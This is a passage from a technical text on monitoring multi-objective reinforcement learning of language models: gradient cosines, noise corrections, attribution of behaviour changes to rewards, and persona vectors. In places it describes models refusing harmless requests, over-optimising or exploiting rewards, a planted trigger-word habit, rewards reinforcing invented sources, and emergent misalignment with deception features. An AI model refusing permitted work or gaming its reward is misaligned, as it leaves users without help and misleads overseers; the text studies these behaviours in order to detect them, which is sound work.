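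Harmlessness falls because the other objective's gradient lowers it by more than its own gradient raises it. With two objectives, this happens whenever the cosine is below $-\lVert g_s\rVert/\lVert g_h\rVert$, which is −0.47 here. If the gradients had been equally long, both objectives would have risen despite the cosine of −0.71. If one gradient is 200 times as long as the other, a cosine of −0.01 is enough to make the weaker objective fall. Identifying which conflicts matter therefore requires logging gradient norms as well as cosines.

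The optimiser matters too. On its first step, Adam moves every parameter by one learning rate, so it turns the summed gradient (2, 1) into a multiple of (1, 1). To a first approximation, this step leaves harmlessness unchanged. A developer should therefore take the inner product with the actual parameter change, not the summed gradient.

In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how well such measures predict training. They compared the update from a reward for individual steps of a mathematical solution with a reference gradient of accuracy, estimated from separately sampled text. Their efficiency measure is $(\mathbb{E}\langle u, \hat h\rangle)^2 / \mathbb{E}\lVert u\rVert^2$, where $u$ is the update and $\hat h$ the reference gradient. For a smooth objective, it is proportional to the largest gain that can be expected from one plain gradient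 step along $u$. After they adjusted for the amount of text generated, the measure ranked versions of the reward in the same order as training did. But it overestimated the accuracy reached with each reward by one to two percentage points, about as much as the gains they hoped to detect.

In another experiment, Singh and colleagues gave the step reward a very high weight. Throughout the run, the part of the update that varied within a response stayed closely aligned with the reference, with a cosine of 0.97 or more, but accuracy fell from 25 to 12 per cent. Entropy nearly tripled, and the policy's KL divergence from its starting point was about 30 times as large as in runs with a low weight. They suspect that the policy over-optimised the reward.

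### Whether any step could improve everything

When the ordinary update lowers an objective, a different update might raise them all. The multiple-gradient descent algorithm, MGDA, looks for one by finding the shortest vector among all weighted averages of the gradients:

$$\min_{\lambda}\; \Big\lVert \sum_k \lambda_k\, g_k \Big\rVert \quad \text{with } \lambda_k \ge 0,\; \sum_k \lambda_k = 1.$$

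In the example, the weights are 5/17 for helpfulness and 12/17 for harmlessness, which give the direction (0.18, 0.71). Its inner product with each gradient is 0.53, so both objectives rise equally fast. Li and colleagues, who apply MGDA to helpfulness and harmlessness, prove that this equality holds for very small steps whenever the weights are strictly between 0 and 1.

*Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization* (2018) summarises Désidéri's result that this vector is either zero, in which case no direction improves every objective at once, or points in a direction that does. Researchers call a point where the vector is zero *Pareto stationary*. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, use the vector's length to measure how close training has come to such a point. They also point out that a weighted sum can miss a direction that improves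 both objectives, as (2, 1) does here.

The length of the MGDA vector depends on the scale of the rewards, and short gradients influence it most. If all the sampled responses are equally safe, the safety gradient is zero, so the MGDA vector is also zero even though the objectives don't conflict. Li and colleagues reduce this sensitivity by first dividing each gradient by its length. In the example, this changes the direction to (0.15, 0.35), along which helpfulness rises 2.12 times as fast as harmlessness, matching the ratio of the gradients' norms. As *Exploring the Potential of Multi-objective Optimization for Single-task Model Learning* (2026) notes, such rescaling can change both the direction and the length of the MGDA vector, so a log should record which version it contains.

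For two gradients scaled to length 1, the MGDA length is $\sqrt{(1+\cos)/2}$, so it gives no information beyond the cosine. It becomes informative with three or more objectives. For example, three gradients of equal length at 120 degrees to each other in a plane have pairwise cosines of −0.5 and add up to zero, so no step improves all three. With only two gradients, a cosine of −0.5 would leave plenty of room to improve both objectives.

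### PCGrad's account of harmful conflict

Counting negative cosines goes back to Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), who trained single networks on several image or control tasks in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*. They hypothesized that conflict does damage when one gradient is also much longer than the other and the loss is strongly curved along the step. The longer gradient then dominates the update, and the curvature makes the dominant task gain less, and the other task lose more, than their gradients predict. They did not consider conflict harmful in itself, since following the average gradient is still the right way to improve the average.

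Yu and colleagues compared the lengths of two gradients using $2ab/(a^2+b^2)$, where $a$ and $b$ are their norms. This is 1 when the lengths are equal and approaches 0 as one gradient becomes much longer than the other. In the example, it is 0.77. When two gradients conflict, their method, PCGrad, removes from each the component that points against the other. The helpfulness gradient becomes (1.5, 1.5) and the harmlessness gradient becomes (0, 1). Moving along their sum, (1.5, 2.5), increases both objectives.

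They also proved that a PCGrad step reaches a loss no higher than an ordinary step does if the cosine is at or below minus the length similarity, the curvature is high enough and the learning rate is large enough. The example fails the first condition, since −0.71 is above −0.77, so the theorem does not apply to it. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) objected that PCGrad has no clear objective at each step. It also took the importance of random projection order as a hint that removing the conflicting part is not always correct.

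Curvature matters for monitoring because every measure in the table assumes that the gradient barely changes over one step. A developer can test that assumption by comparing the predicted change in an objective, $\langle g_k, \Delta\theta\rangle$, with the measured change in its reward on the same prompts. A large, consistent gap suggests that the steps are too large for the assumption to hold.

### How rewards and responses produce a cosine

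Because the objectives share the same response gradients $s_i$, a developer can trace where a conflict comes from. Let $a_{k,i}$ be the weight that objective $k$ gives response $i$, such as its centred reward. Then

$$\langle g_j, g_k\rangle = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i}\sum_{l} a_{j,i}\, a_{k,l}\,\langle s_i, s_l\rangle = \frac{1}{N^2}\; a_j^{\top} K\, a_k, \qquad K_{il} = \langle s_i, s_l\rangle.$$

The vectors $a_j$ and $a_k$ come from the reward logs. Only the entries of the matrix $K$, which are the similarities between response gradients, require a backward pass through the model. Once a developer has $K$, adding another objective requires only its scores. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, prove the cosine version for GRPO, comparing the gradient from correct answer labels with the gradient from labels that the model guessed by majority vote. Zhu, Jin and colleagues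 (2026), in *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, derive a related formula for gradients from different tasks. They note that the weights for each prompt sum to zero, so any direction shared by all responses to a prompt cancels out.

The four responses from the previous section (a dangerous answer, two hedges and a refusal) show how $K$ affects the cosine between the objectives when the rewards stay the same. If the response gradients all have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, the cosine equals the correlation between the rewards, −0.86. If the dangerous answer and the more helpful hedge instead have gradients with a similarity of 0.8, and so do the refusal and the less helpful hedge, the cosine becomes −0.97. If only the dangerous answer and the refusal have similar gradients, again at 0.8, it becomes −0.60.

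Wang and colleagues also prove a limit on how far $K$ can move the cosine for a single prompt. The limit depends on the distance between the two sets of advantages and on $K$'s condition number, which measures how unevenly it stretches different combinations of responses. In the case with two similar pairs, the condition number is 9 and the cosine cannot be above −0.18. Strongly opposed rewards guarantee a conflict unless the response gradients are very uneven. When rewards are nearly uncorrelated, the sign of the cosine depends on $K$, so the gradients can provide information that isn't in the reward logs.

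### How noise shrinks a cosine

A gradient from one batch is the true gradient, meaning the average over endless fresh batches, plus sampling noise. Its *reliability* $\rho$ is the share of its expected squared length that comes from the true gradient. If the noise in two gradients is independent, the measured cosine is approximately

$$\cos_{\text{measured}} \approx \sqrt{\rho_j\, \rho_k}\; \cos_{\text{true}}.$$

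When both reliabilities are 0.1, a true cosine of −0.5 is measured as −0.05. Dividing the measured cosine by the square root of the product of the reliabilities reverses this shrinkage. Charles Spearman introduced this correction for correlations in 1904, and *When Does Training on Downscaled Images Yield the Same Gradients?* (Ji, 2026) applies it to gradients of an image-generating model. An objective's reliability $\rho$ can be estimated from the cosine between its gradients on two independent batches, which has an expected value of about $\rho$.

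Noise can easily look like disagreement. When Ji compared gradients from full-size and slightly shrunken images, the uncorrected gap was 0.100 with four random draws per image, 0.035 with eight and −0.016 with sixteen. Repeating a measurement at several sample sizes helps check for this, because a true disagreement should level off as the sample grows.

Under the Spearman–Brown formula, making a batch $M$ times as large raises its reliability from $\rho$ to $M\rho/(1+(M-1)\rho)$. Starting from 0.1, a developer needs 9 times as many independent prompts to reach 0.5 and 81 times as many to reach 0.9. The same formula converts a reliability measured on half-batches to the full batch. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026), which measures how irrelevant context affects a model's answers, uses it this way; a half-sample reliability of 0.60 becomes 0.75 for the full sample.

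Policy gradient measurements can be noisy even with many samples. *GradAlign* (2026) measured the cosine between each training problem's gradient and a validation gradient twice, on a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model. The two sets of results correlated at 0.30 with 32 responses per problem, 0.49 with 128 and 0.79 with 512. If reliability had improved as it does when averaging independent repeats, the correlation would have risen from 0.30 to 0.63 with 128 responses and 0.87 with 512. Measuring reliability at the batch size in use is therefore safer than extrapolating from a smaller one.

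The correction fails when the reliabilities are close to zero. In *Measured or Real?*, Li and Ni (2026) applied it to two measures of how difficult images are for a classifier. The corrected correlations were beyond ±1 in 70 of 100 image classes, and the largest was about 24,000. They prove that the correction's expected squared error is infinite under mild conditions, even when the correlation and the reliabilities come from separate training runs. Their rule is to correct only if both reliabilities pass a significance test, and then to divide by the upper ends of the reliabilities' confidence intervals. For gradients, the equivalent is to report "not measurable at this batch size" when an objective's gradients from different batches don't agree.

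### Noise from shared responses

The noise in gradients from the same batch isn't independent, because the gradients are computed from the same responses. An unusual response that scores high on two rewards pushes both gradients in the same direction by chance. If it scores high on one reward and low on the other, this noise looks like conflict between the objectives.

Correlated noise can push the measured cosine up or down. Suppose that two true gradients have length 1 and a cosine of −0.5, and that noise adds 9 to each one's squared length, giving both a reliability of 0.1. If the noise is independent, the measured cosine is −0.05. If the noise in the two gradients has a correlation of 0.3, the expected inner product is −0.5 + 2.7 = 2.2, and the measured cosine is about +0.22. With a correlation of −0.3, it is about −0.32. Spearman's correction can't remove this error because it assumes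 independent errors.

In the identity, the shared noise enters through the $N$ terms that multiply a response's gradient by itself. These terms dominate when different responses have nearly perpendicular gradients of similar length. The same-batch cosine then gives little information beyond the correlation between the centred rewards.

The remedy is to compare gradients from different responses. Split the batch by prompt into halves $A$ and $B$, and calculate

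$$\widehat{\cos}_{jk} = \frac{\tfrac12\left(\langle g_j^A, g_k^B\rangle + \langle g_j^B, g_k^A\rangle\right)}{\sqrt{\langle g_j^A, g_j^B\rangle\,\langle g_k^A, g_k^B\rangle}}.$$

Each inner product now pairs independent samples, so the noise contributes zero on average. In the example with reliabilities of 0.1, the expected numerator is −0.5 and both expected products under the root are 1, regardless of how the noise is correlated. Splitting by prompt also keeps each GRPO group whole. The denominator serves the same purpose as Spearman's correction and can be just as unstable.

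Researchers who use MGDA for training have also turned to independent batches. *Mitigating Gradient Bias in Multi-objective Learning* (2022) explains that noisy gradients bias MGDA's direction, and that reducing this bias with ever larger batches may be infeasible in reinforcement learning because it requires ever more sampled responses. Chen, Fernando and colleagues (2023), in *Three-Way Trade-Off in Multi-Objective Learning*, instead draw two independent batches, which gives an unbiased estimate of all the inner products. *From Dual Tracking to Clipping* (2026) also samples independently, to remove the covariance that comes from using one batch twice. Noise also distorts the length of the MGDA vector. Two exactly opposite gradients of length 1 should give a vector of length 0, but with the same amount of independent noise as above, they give one of length about 2.1. A developer who relies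 on same-batch gradients could therefore miss the point at which no further joint improvement is possible.

Whether to remove shared noise depends on the purpose. The same-batch gradients, including their noise, describe exactly how each objective contributed to the step that training took. To predict whether that step will improve an objective on new prompts, the developer should compute $g_k$ on prompts that the update did not use. Otherwise its inner product with the update contains the term $w_k\lVert g_k\rVert^2$, where $g_k$ is here the gradient before weighting. This term is about ten times too large when the reliability is 0.1, and it makes almost any objective appear to be improving.

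### Smoothing

Splitting the batch removes the bias but leaves each estimate noisy, so a developer usually needs to average over steps, for example by keeping a running average of each objective's gradient. With a decay of 0.9, this reduces the noise about as much as averaging 19 batches, which would raise a reliability of 0.1 to 0.68 if the true gradient stayed the same. Shared noise still biases a comparison of these running averages unless the developer keeps separate averages for $A$ and $B$.

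A running average of gradients mixes several versions of the model, since the policy changes from step to step. Averaging the cross-half inner products avoids this because each product compares gradients from a single version. The developer then calculates the cosine once, from the averages. Averaging the individual cosines would give too much influence to steps whose denominators happened to be close to zero. Both kinds of smoothing hide a conflict that appears and disappears within the window, so the window should be shorter than the changes the developer wants to detect.

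Counting the steps with a negative cosine avoids division, but the count is easy to misread. If noise dominates and is independent between the objectives, they will appear to conflict on about half the steps even when the true gradients are perpendicular.

### What a cosine near zero means

In a space with $d$ dimensions, two random directions have a typical cosine of about $1/\sqrt d$, or roughly one in a million for a model with as many parameters as DeepSeek-R1. Zhu and colleagues use this effect to explain why reinforcement learning on different tasks produces nearly perpendicular updates. They argue that what remains after centring is small and independent between tasks. A developer should therefore expect a value near zero by default. Such a value doesn't show that the objectives are compatible, because low reliability and prompts with little in common also produce it.

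*Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* (2026) shows how much data it takes to overcome this for a different kind of vector, directions in a model's activations, each estimated as the difference between average activations on harmful and harmless prompts. If the noise is equal in every dimension, two independent estimates of the same direction have an expected cosine of about $1/(1+4/\kappa)$, where $\kappa$ is the number of samples per class, times the squared signal-to-noise ratio, divided by the number of dimensions. The expected cosine is about 0.5 when $\kappa$ is 4 and 0.09 when it is 0.4. At a fixed signal-to-noise ratio, ten times as many dimensions require ten times as many samples to keep the same expected cosine.

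Gradient noise varies across dimensions, so $1/\sqrt d$ is a poor threshold for real gradients. A shuffled-reward baseline is better. The developer randomly reassigns one objective's scores among the responses to each prompt, recomputes that objective's gradient, and repeats this many times. The responses and the spread of the scores stay the same, so the resulting cosines are the ones that batch produces when the reward is unrelated to the text. Singh and colleagues ran a version of this test by shuffling the step reward within each response. For the part of the update that varies within a response, the mean cosine with the reference gradient was 0.84 for the real reward and −0.01 ± 0.06 for the shuffled one.

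Shuffling destroys the correlation between the two rewards, so it doesn't detect shared noise. When both gradients come from the same batch, their cosine can fall far outside the shuffled range merely because the rewards were correlated on those responses. The shuffled baseline therefore works best with the split-batch estimate.

### Layers and attention heads

A cosine over the whole model can also be near zero because agreement in one part cancels conflict in another. The total inner product is the sum of the inner products in each layer. In a two-layer model, for example, the total cosine is zero if the two objectives' gradients are identical in one layer, opposite in the other, and equally long in both. Layers where both gradients are long count the most, so a severe conflict in a layer with short gradients hardly affects the total.

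Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global*, measure conflict in each attention head, one of the many small units through which a transformer passes information between tokens. Their gradients come from supervised losses on two separate datasets, harmful prompts and general benchmark questions, rather than from two rewards on the same responses. They score the conflict in head $h$ as

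$$O(h) = \frac{1 - \cos\big(g_{\text{safe}}(h),\, g_{\text{util}}(h)\big)}{2},$$

which is 0 for full agreement, 0.5 for perpendicular gradients and 1 for exact opposition. Because a head can have opposed gradients and little effect on behaviour, they also switch off each head in turn and record the changes in benchmark accuracy and in refusals. They rank the heads on both, from 0 to 1, and multiply the conflict score by $\exp(\text{accuracy rank} - \text{refusal rank})$. This factor is 2.7 for the head that matters most to accuracy and least to refusals, and 0.37 in the opposite case.

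Measuring many parts separately makes false alarms more likely. In a model with 1,024 heads, a threshold that noise crosses 5 per cent of the time would flag about 51 heads even if there were no real conflict. Each head needs its own shuffled baseline, and a flagged head should be flagged again in a second batch. Measuring a single layer, by contrast, can miss real conflict. Li and colleagues use only the last layer's gradients, to save memory, so they can't detect conflict in other layers.

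### A measurement protocol

1. Before training, choose the objectives, the parts of the model to compare and the size of the measurement batch. Record whether the gradients include the reward weights and whether they are raw gradients or shares of the Adam step.
2. At regular intervals, sample responses from the current policy to prompts that the next update will not use. Score every response on every objective, and save the correlations between the centred rewards.
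3. Split the prompts into two random halves and compute each objective's gradient on each half.
4. Save the cross-half inner products for every pair of objectives and for each objective with itself. The self-products estimate the squared norms. Average all of them over a short window of steps.
5. Report a corrected cosine only if both self-products are clearly above zero. Otherwise report that the batch was too small.
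6. Compare the result with shuffled rewards, for the whole model and for each layer.
7. After the update, take the inner product of each objective's gradient with the actual parameter change, and compare this prediction with the change in that objective's reward on the same prompts.

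## Tracing an objective's gradient to changes in behaviour

The cosine between two objectives' gradients can show that the objectives conflict, but not which behaviours they conflict over. A developer can't tell from reading billions of numbers whether a model is learning to refuse or to flatter. They can instead choose a behaviour, work out which parameter changes would increase it, and check how far each objective moved the parameters in that direction.

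### Probe gradients

A *probe behaviour* is one that the developer measures on prompts kept out of training. Safety training often makes models refuse harmless requests, so suppose the probe prompts are questions that only sound dangerous, such as how to kill a process on a computer. Let $b(\theta)$ be the probability that the policy refuses such a prompt. Its gradient has the same form as a reward gradient, with refusals in place of rewards:

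$$\nabla_\theta b = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\left(\mathbb{1}_{\text{refusal}}(y) - b\right) \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right].$$

If $\Delta\theta_k$ is objective $k$'s share of the actual parameter change, then for a small change

$$b(\theta + \Delta\theta) - b(\theta) \approx \sum_k \langle \nabla_\theta b,\, \Delta\theta_k \rangle.$$

Each term estimates how much one objective changed the behaviour. The terms add up exactly to the predicted total change, as long as weight decay has its own term.

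When refusals are rare, the estimate of $\nabla_\theta b$ is noisy because few sampled responses contain one. A developer can instead use fixed text as the probe, for example the log probability of a standard refusal minus that of a helpful answer. This works even before the model has refused anything, but the text has to resemble what the model writes. Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, used GRPO to strengthen a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model's planted habit of answering the nonsense word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT". The gradient of the planted word had cosines of 0.11 to 0.30 with a probe built from places where the model wrote it, but −0.11 to 0.00 with a probe that put the word at the start of the reply. The fixed refusal should therefore come from the model's own refusals once it has produced some.

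### TracIn

This calculation goes back to TracIn, which Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, developed to measure how single training examples affect a model's loss on a test example. In its ideal form, training uses one example at a time, and TracIn credits each example with the fall in test loss whenever training uses it. These credits add up exactly to the total fall in test loss over the run. With batches, there is no obvious way to divide the fall among examples that act at the same time, so TracIn uses a first-order approximation. For batches of size $B$ and learning rate $\eta_t$,

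$$\text{TracIn}(z, z') = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{t:\, z \in \text{batch } t} \eta_t\, \langle \nabla_\theta \ell(\theta_t, z'),\, \nabla_\theta \ell(\theta_t, z) \rangle,$$

where $z$ is the training example and $z'$ the test example. Objectives also act at the same time. Putting objectives in place of training examples and a probe score in place of the test loss gives the formula for probe behaviours, summed over steps.

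The evidence for TracIn comes from gradients of single examples in supervised training. In a small network that classifies handwritten digits, the predicted and actual changes in test loss at each step had a correlation of 0.978. In another test, Pruthi and colleagues mislabelled a tenth of the images in a training set and ranked all the images by their influence on their own loss. The top fifth of the ranking contained over 80 per cent of the mislabelled images, compared with under 50 per cent for two rival methods.

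Computing probe gradients at every step would be slow, so TracIn uses saved checkpoints to approximate the steps around them. Scores from one checkpoint in the middle of training matched the step-by-step scores better than scores from the last checkpoint, where the loss had flattened and the gradients were small. To trace objectives this way, the training software can add up each objective's share of the parameter change between two checkpoints and take the inner product of that sum with a probe gradient.

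### An example with refusals

Suppose a developer saves two checkpoints 100 steps apart and uses the probe gradient from the first. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Source of the change | Refusals of harmless requests (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Harmlessness reward | +0.8 |
| Helpfulness reward | −0.5 |
| KL penalty | −0.1 |
| Predicted total | +0.2 |
| Measured change | +0.25 |
| Remainder | +0.05 |

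The KL penalty lowers refusals here because the reference model refused less often. A developer who tracked only the refusal rate might ignore its quarter-point rise. The split suggests that the harmlessness reward is pushing refusals up three times as fast as the net rate, and that the helpfulness reward is offsetting most of that increase. If the helpfulness reward later reached its ceiling, refusals could climb faster.

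The close match between the predicted and measured totals gives only limited support for this reading, because it tests the prediction only for the combined change. Shares of +2.8, −2.5 and −0.1 would have given the same total.

Measuring such a small change is also difficult. If the model refuses 5 per cent of the probe prompts and the developer samples 10,000 responses at each checkpoint, the difference in refusal rate has a standard error of 0.31 percentage points, more than the change itself. The developer does better to reuse the first checkpoint's responses and weight each by the ratio of its new probability to its old one. If these ratios typically differ from 1 by 10 per cent, the standard error falls to about 0.02 points.

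### Where the remainder comes from

Part of the remainder comes from curvature, because the probe gradient changes as the parameters move. If $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $b$, the next term in the approximation is

$$\tfrac12\, \Delta\theta^\top H\, \Delta\theta = \tfrac12 \sum_k \Delta\theta_k^\top H\, \Delta\theta_k + \sum_{j<k} \Delta\theta_j^\top H\, \Delta\theta_k.$$

The first sum contains each objective's own curvature. The second contains interactions between pairs of objectives, which belong to no single objective, such as a harmlessness effect that depends on how far helpfulness has already moved the model.

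*Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) measured such errors for single training steps of GPT-2, a small language model. The first-order estimate of the change in loss was generally off by less than 10 per cent, and including the second-order term reduced the error to under 4 per cent. The paper divided credit among training examples by the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint result. Applied to objectives, the rule gives each objective half of every pairwise interaction it takes part in. A developer can get the same split without computing second derivatives by averaging the probe gradients from the two checkpoints, as long as the curvature is roughly constant between them.

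The probe gradient is estimated from a limited number of prompts, so it is noisy. If those prompts are separate from the training batches, the noise adds variance to the inner products without biasing them, although it would bias a cosine. Recomputing the table on random resamples of the probe prompts gives an error range for each row. The remainder also includes noise in the measured change.

A larger error can arise if the developer uses raw gradients instead of shares of the Adam step. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) predicted how dropping single examples from supervised training would affect the final model, then retrained without them to check. On a 1-billion-parameter Llama model at the lowest learning rate they tried, the rank correlation between predictions and results was 0.33 when they assumed plain gradient descent and 0.67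 when they accounted for AdamW, the optimiser used in training. At a learning rate 12 times as high, the correlations were 0.16 and 0.28. In smaller networks, they found that errors built up with the number of remaining steps, so checkpoints should be close together.

### Attribution in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, each update changes the responses that the model will learn from next. In *A Snapshot of Influence*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by treating each round of PPO separately, since the data are fixed within a round. They computed gradients for single training records, rather than for objectives, and took their inner products with the gradient of a target. The two targets were the log probability of a chosen action, which is a simple behaviour to probe, and a stand-in for the expected reward.

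To check the scores, Hu and colleagues removed records that appeared to lower the expected reward and repeated the round from the same checkpoint. The retrained policies consistently did better. They then filtered every round while training GPT-Neo, a 2.7-billion-parameter language model, to be less toxic. The filter removed about half of the records, and the filtered run surpassed the ordinary one in about a quarter of the time. In simpler environments, removing records at random did worse than removing none, so the benefit didn't come merely from using less data. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) also uses approximate attribution to filter responses during PPO training of language models.

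A filter can be useful even if its scores are poor predictors of the effect of removing data. In *RL-IF*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained two simulated robots for two rounds, then removed subsets of the data and retrained, letting the new policies collect fresh data. TracIn's scores had rank correlations of only 0.055 and 0.138 with the measured effects. Tracking how each record's influence passed through later updates raised the correlations to 0.192 and 0.218. In a lunar-landing game, some records that looked harmful at first helped after several more rounds. An objective's effect may be easier to trace than a record's because its share of the gradient pools many responses, but Liu and colleagues did not test this.

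Nautiyal's experiment shows how a method can appear to find the cause of a behaviour without detecting the behaviour. The experiment planted a habit by adding a bonus reward to some early responses. In a closely matched earlier version, retraining without the boosted responses reduced the habit's frequency by 35, 15 and 30 points in three runs, while removing equally many other responses had no effect. TracIn and similar methods identified the boosted responses at over four times the rate expected by chance. But ranking training steps by gradient length alone, with no reference to the habit, did at least as well in two of the three runs. The bonus made rewards vary within groups, which lengthened GRPO's gradients.

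The same confusion could affect a table of objectives, since an objective's share of the gradient can have a large inner product with any probe simply because its norm is large. The shuffled baseline used for cosines works here too, with refusal labels shuffled instead of rewards. If the value in the harmlessness row often reaches 0.8 with shuffled labels, the original value is weak evidence of an effect on refusals.

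### Persona vectors as a training monitor

Another way to monitor behaviour, which takes less compute, uses a model's *activations*, the numbers it computes while processing text. A *persona vector* is a direction among these activations that corresponds to a trait, such as sycophancy. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, prompt a model to display a trait and then its opposite. A judge model discards responses that are incoherent or don't match the prompt. The persona vector is the difference between the two sets' average activations.

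The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes two ways to monitor training with these vectors. Developers can project a model's activations at the last token of a prompt onto a trait's vector to predict how strongly the next response will show that trait. They can also screen training data by comparing the projection of a training response with that of the model's own response to the same prompt. A large difference suggests that training on the example will shift the trait.

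Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, derive this comparison from a gradient inner product. They start with a training example's influence on the activation along a trait vector $v$. Ignoring curvature leaves an inner product like TracIn's, which the chain rule turns into

$$v^\top J_{\text{probe}}\, J_{\text{train}}^\top\, \nabla_a \ell,$$

where $a$ stands for the activations and each $J$ describes how the parameters affect them on one text. Replacing the product of the two $J$ matrices with the identity leaves $v^\top \nabla_a \ell$. The last step replaces this gradient with the difference in activations between the training response and the model's own. The shortcut therefore ignores whether the probe and training texts depend on the same parameters.

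That may be why it works best when the two kinds of text are similar. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on datasets in which half the examples contained bad medical advice, insecure code or other flaws. They scored the examples, removed those with the highest scores and retrained. Projections did well when the training data resembled the test questions, as with medical advice. The simplest version uses only the training response's projection, and it sometimes failed completely on flawed mathematics solutions. For 1,000 examples, full gradient attribution took about 1,160 seconds, the version that compares the training response with the model's own took 142, and the simplest version took 57.

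In reinforcement learning, the training responses are the model's own, so comparing them with its usual responses would show little. An alternative is to multiply each response's projection by its centred reward and average the products. If the four responses from the earlier example (a dangerous answer, two hedges and a refusal) have projections of −1.0, −0.2, 0.4 and 1.2 onto a refusal direction, the average product is −0.32 for helpfulness and +0.28 for harmlessness. These averages show which traits each reward favours in the sampled responses without requiring gradients, but they don't show how far the update will move the model.

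A fixed vector is useful as a monitor only if its meaning stays the same during training. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) extracted directions for three concepts before and after reinforcement learning and found a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 between each concept's two directions, even when the model had learned to exploit its reward. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that vectors from early in pretraining could still steer the finished model. In the model they studied, most of the suppression of harmful traits happened during training on preference pairs, and the later reinforcement learning on checkable tasks added little.

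Persona vectors have also predicted side effects of training. *Shifting the Gradient* (2026) added a trait's vector to the model's activations during fine-tuning so that the model would have less need to learn the trait. Before fine-tuning, cosines between the training gradients and persona vectors suggested that an "evil" vector would protect against both evil and sycophantic behaviour, while a sycophancy vector would protect only against sycophancy. The fine-tuned models' behaviour matched these predictions. The gradients came from supervised losses, so the results don't show how well the method would separate the effects of several rewards.

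### Training again without one objective

The developer can check a row of the table directly by removing that objective and training again. They copy a checkpoint, including the optimiser's running averages, and continue training one copy as usual. They train the other with the same prompts and random seeds, but set the weight of that objective to zero. After 100 steps, they compare the two copies on the probe behaviour. In the invented example, refusals should fall by 0.6 points without the harmlessness reward, instead of rising by 0.2 with it.

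In GRPO, removing a reward also changes the divisor applied to the others. In the four-response example, this roughly halved helpfulness's contribution. If the helpfulness row also halved, refusals would fall by only 0.35 points, even with every estimate in the table correct. The developer should keep the divisor calculated from the full reward to test the table, but let it change to find out what would happen if the company dropped the reward. The developer has to make the same choice for Adam's second moment.

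One pair of runs isn't enough, because behaviour varies between runs for other reasons. In three runs with identical settings, Nautiyal's planted habit appeared in 100, 40 and 70 per cent of test responses. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a model's preferences for particular animals shifted in both directions during fine-tuning, even though its training data favoured none of them. Preferences that started stronger fluctuated more, with correlations of 0.83 and 0.87 in two settings. The developer therefore needs several ordinary copies trained with different seeds to measure how much the refusal rate varies when nothing has been removed.

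A removal experiment can also miss a real influence. Pruthi and colleagues point out that deleting one of several near-copies from a dataset may change nothing, even if the copies together matter a lot. The same applies to two safety rewards that score responses almost identically. The table would show both raising refusals, but removing either would have little effect as long as the other had enough weight. Removing both would reveal their joint influence.

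### Order, combinations and unknown effects

Even an accurate table doesn't fully describe what an objective "teaches", partly because the objective's effect depends on later training. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) estimates how removing an example at one step would change the final model. An early text about quantum computing, for instance, matters less if similar texts appear later. In a 410-million-parameter language model, influence was high briefly at the start, low for most of training, and higher again towards the end.

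A harmlessness reward could likewise raise refusals in the first 100 steps without affecting the final model, because later helpfulness training reversed the change or later safety training would have produced it anyway. Summing the rows over all checkpoints describes what happened during training, but doesn't show how the final model would differ if the developer had left an objective out from the start.

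Objectives can also produce a behaviour together that neither would produce alone. Suppose a formatting reward favours a list of sources at the end of each answer, and a grader gives higher rewards to longer lists. Before the model writes any lists, the grader's reward can't reinforce invented sources, because no sampled response contains them. Once the formatting reward has made lists common, the grader's reward starts to reinforce lists padded with invented sources, and it gets nearly all the credit for them in the table.

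Training four branches from the same early checkpoint would reveal how the two rewards interact. If invented sources appear in 1 per cent of answers with neither reward, 1 per cent with either one alone and 12 per cent with both, the interaction is 12 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 11 percentage points. The branches have to run long enough for the lists to appear. Liu and colleagues found that a record's effect on later sampling added almost nothing to its direct effect on the parameters, but they tested only two rounds and caution that the result may not hold elsewhere.

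A probe can detect only a behaviour that someone has thought to measure. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) describes fine-tuning data that look harmless but shift a model's preferences. In one case, the share of responses favouring pandas rose from 13.4 to 30.0 per cent. A method applied before training predicted 25.8 per cent, but a developer would first have had to ask about pandas. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) creates many such datasets to test prediction methods, one of which is to ask a language model what side effects to expect. A developer could ask a model the same question about each reward and use the answers as ideas for probes.

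Another approach is to compare a model's internal features before and after training, without choosing a behaviour first. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) did this for four models that became broadly harmful after fine-tuning on narrow harmful data. Features related to sarcasm, deception and manipulation had grown stronger, while some related to safety had weakened. Artificially activating single features made models that had been safe respond harmfully up to 62 per cent of the time, which showed that the features affected behaviour.

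This comparison covers the whole of training, so it can't attribute a change to one reward. But the developer can turn a feature that grows stronger into a new probe and recompute the table from saved checkpoints and shares. The developer can also add one objective's accumulated share several times to a copy of the earlier checkpoint and read what the copy writes. This requires no list of behaviours, but exaggerating the change may produce effects that the original training never had.

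## The cost of separate gradients in large models

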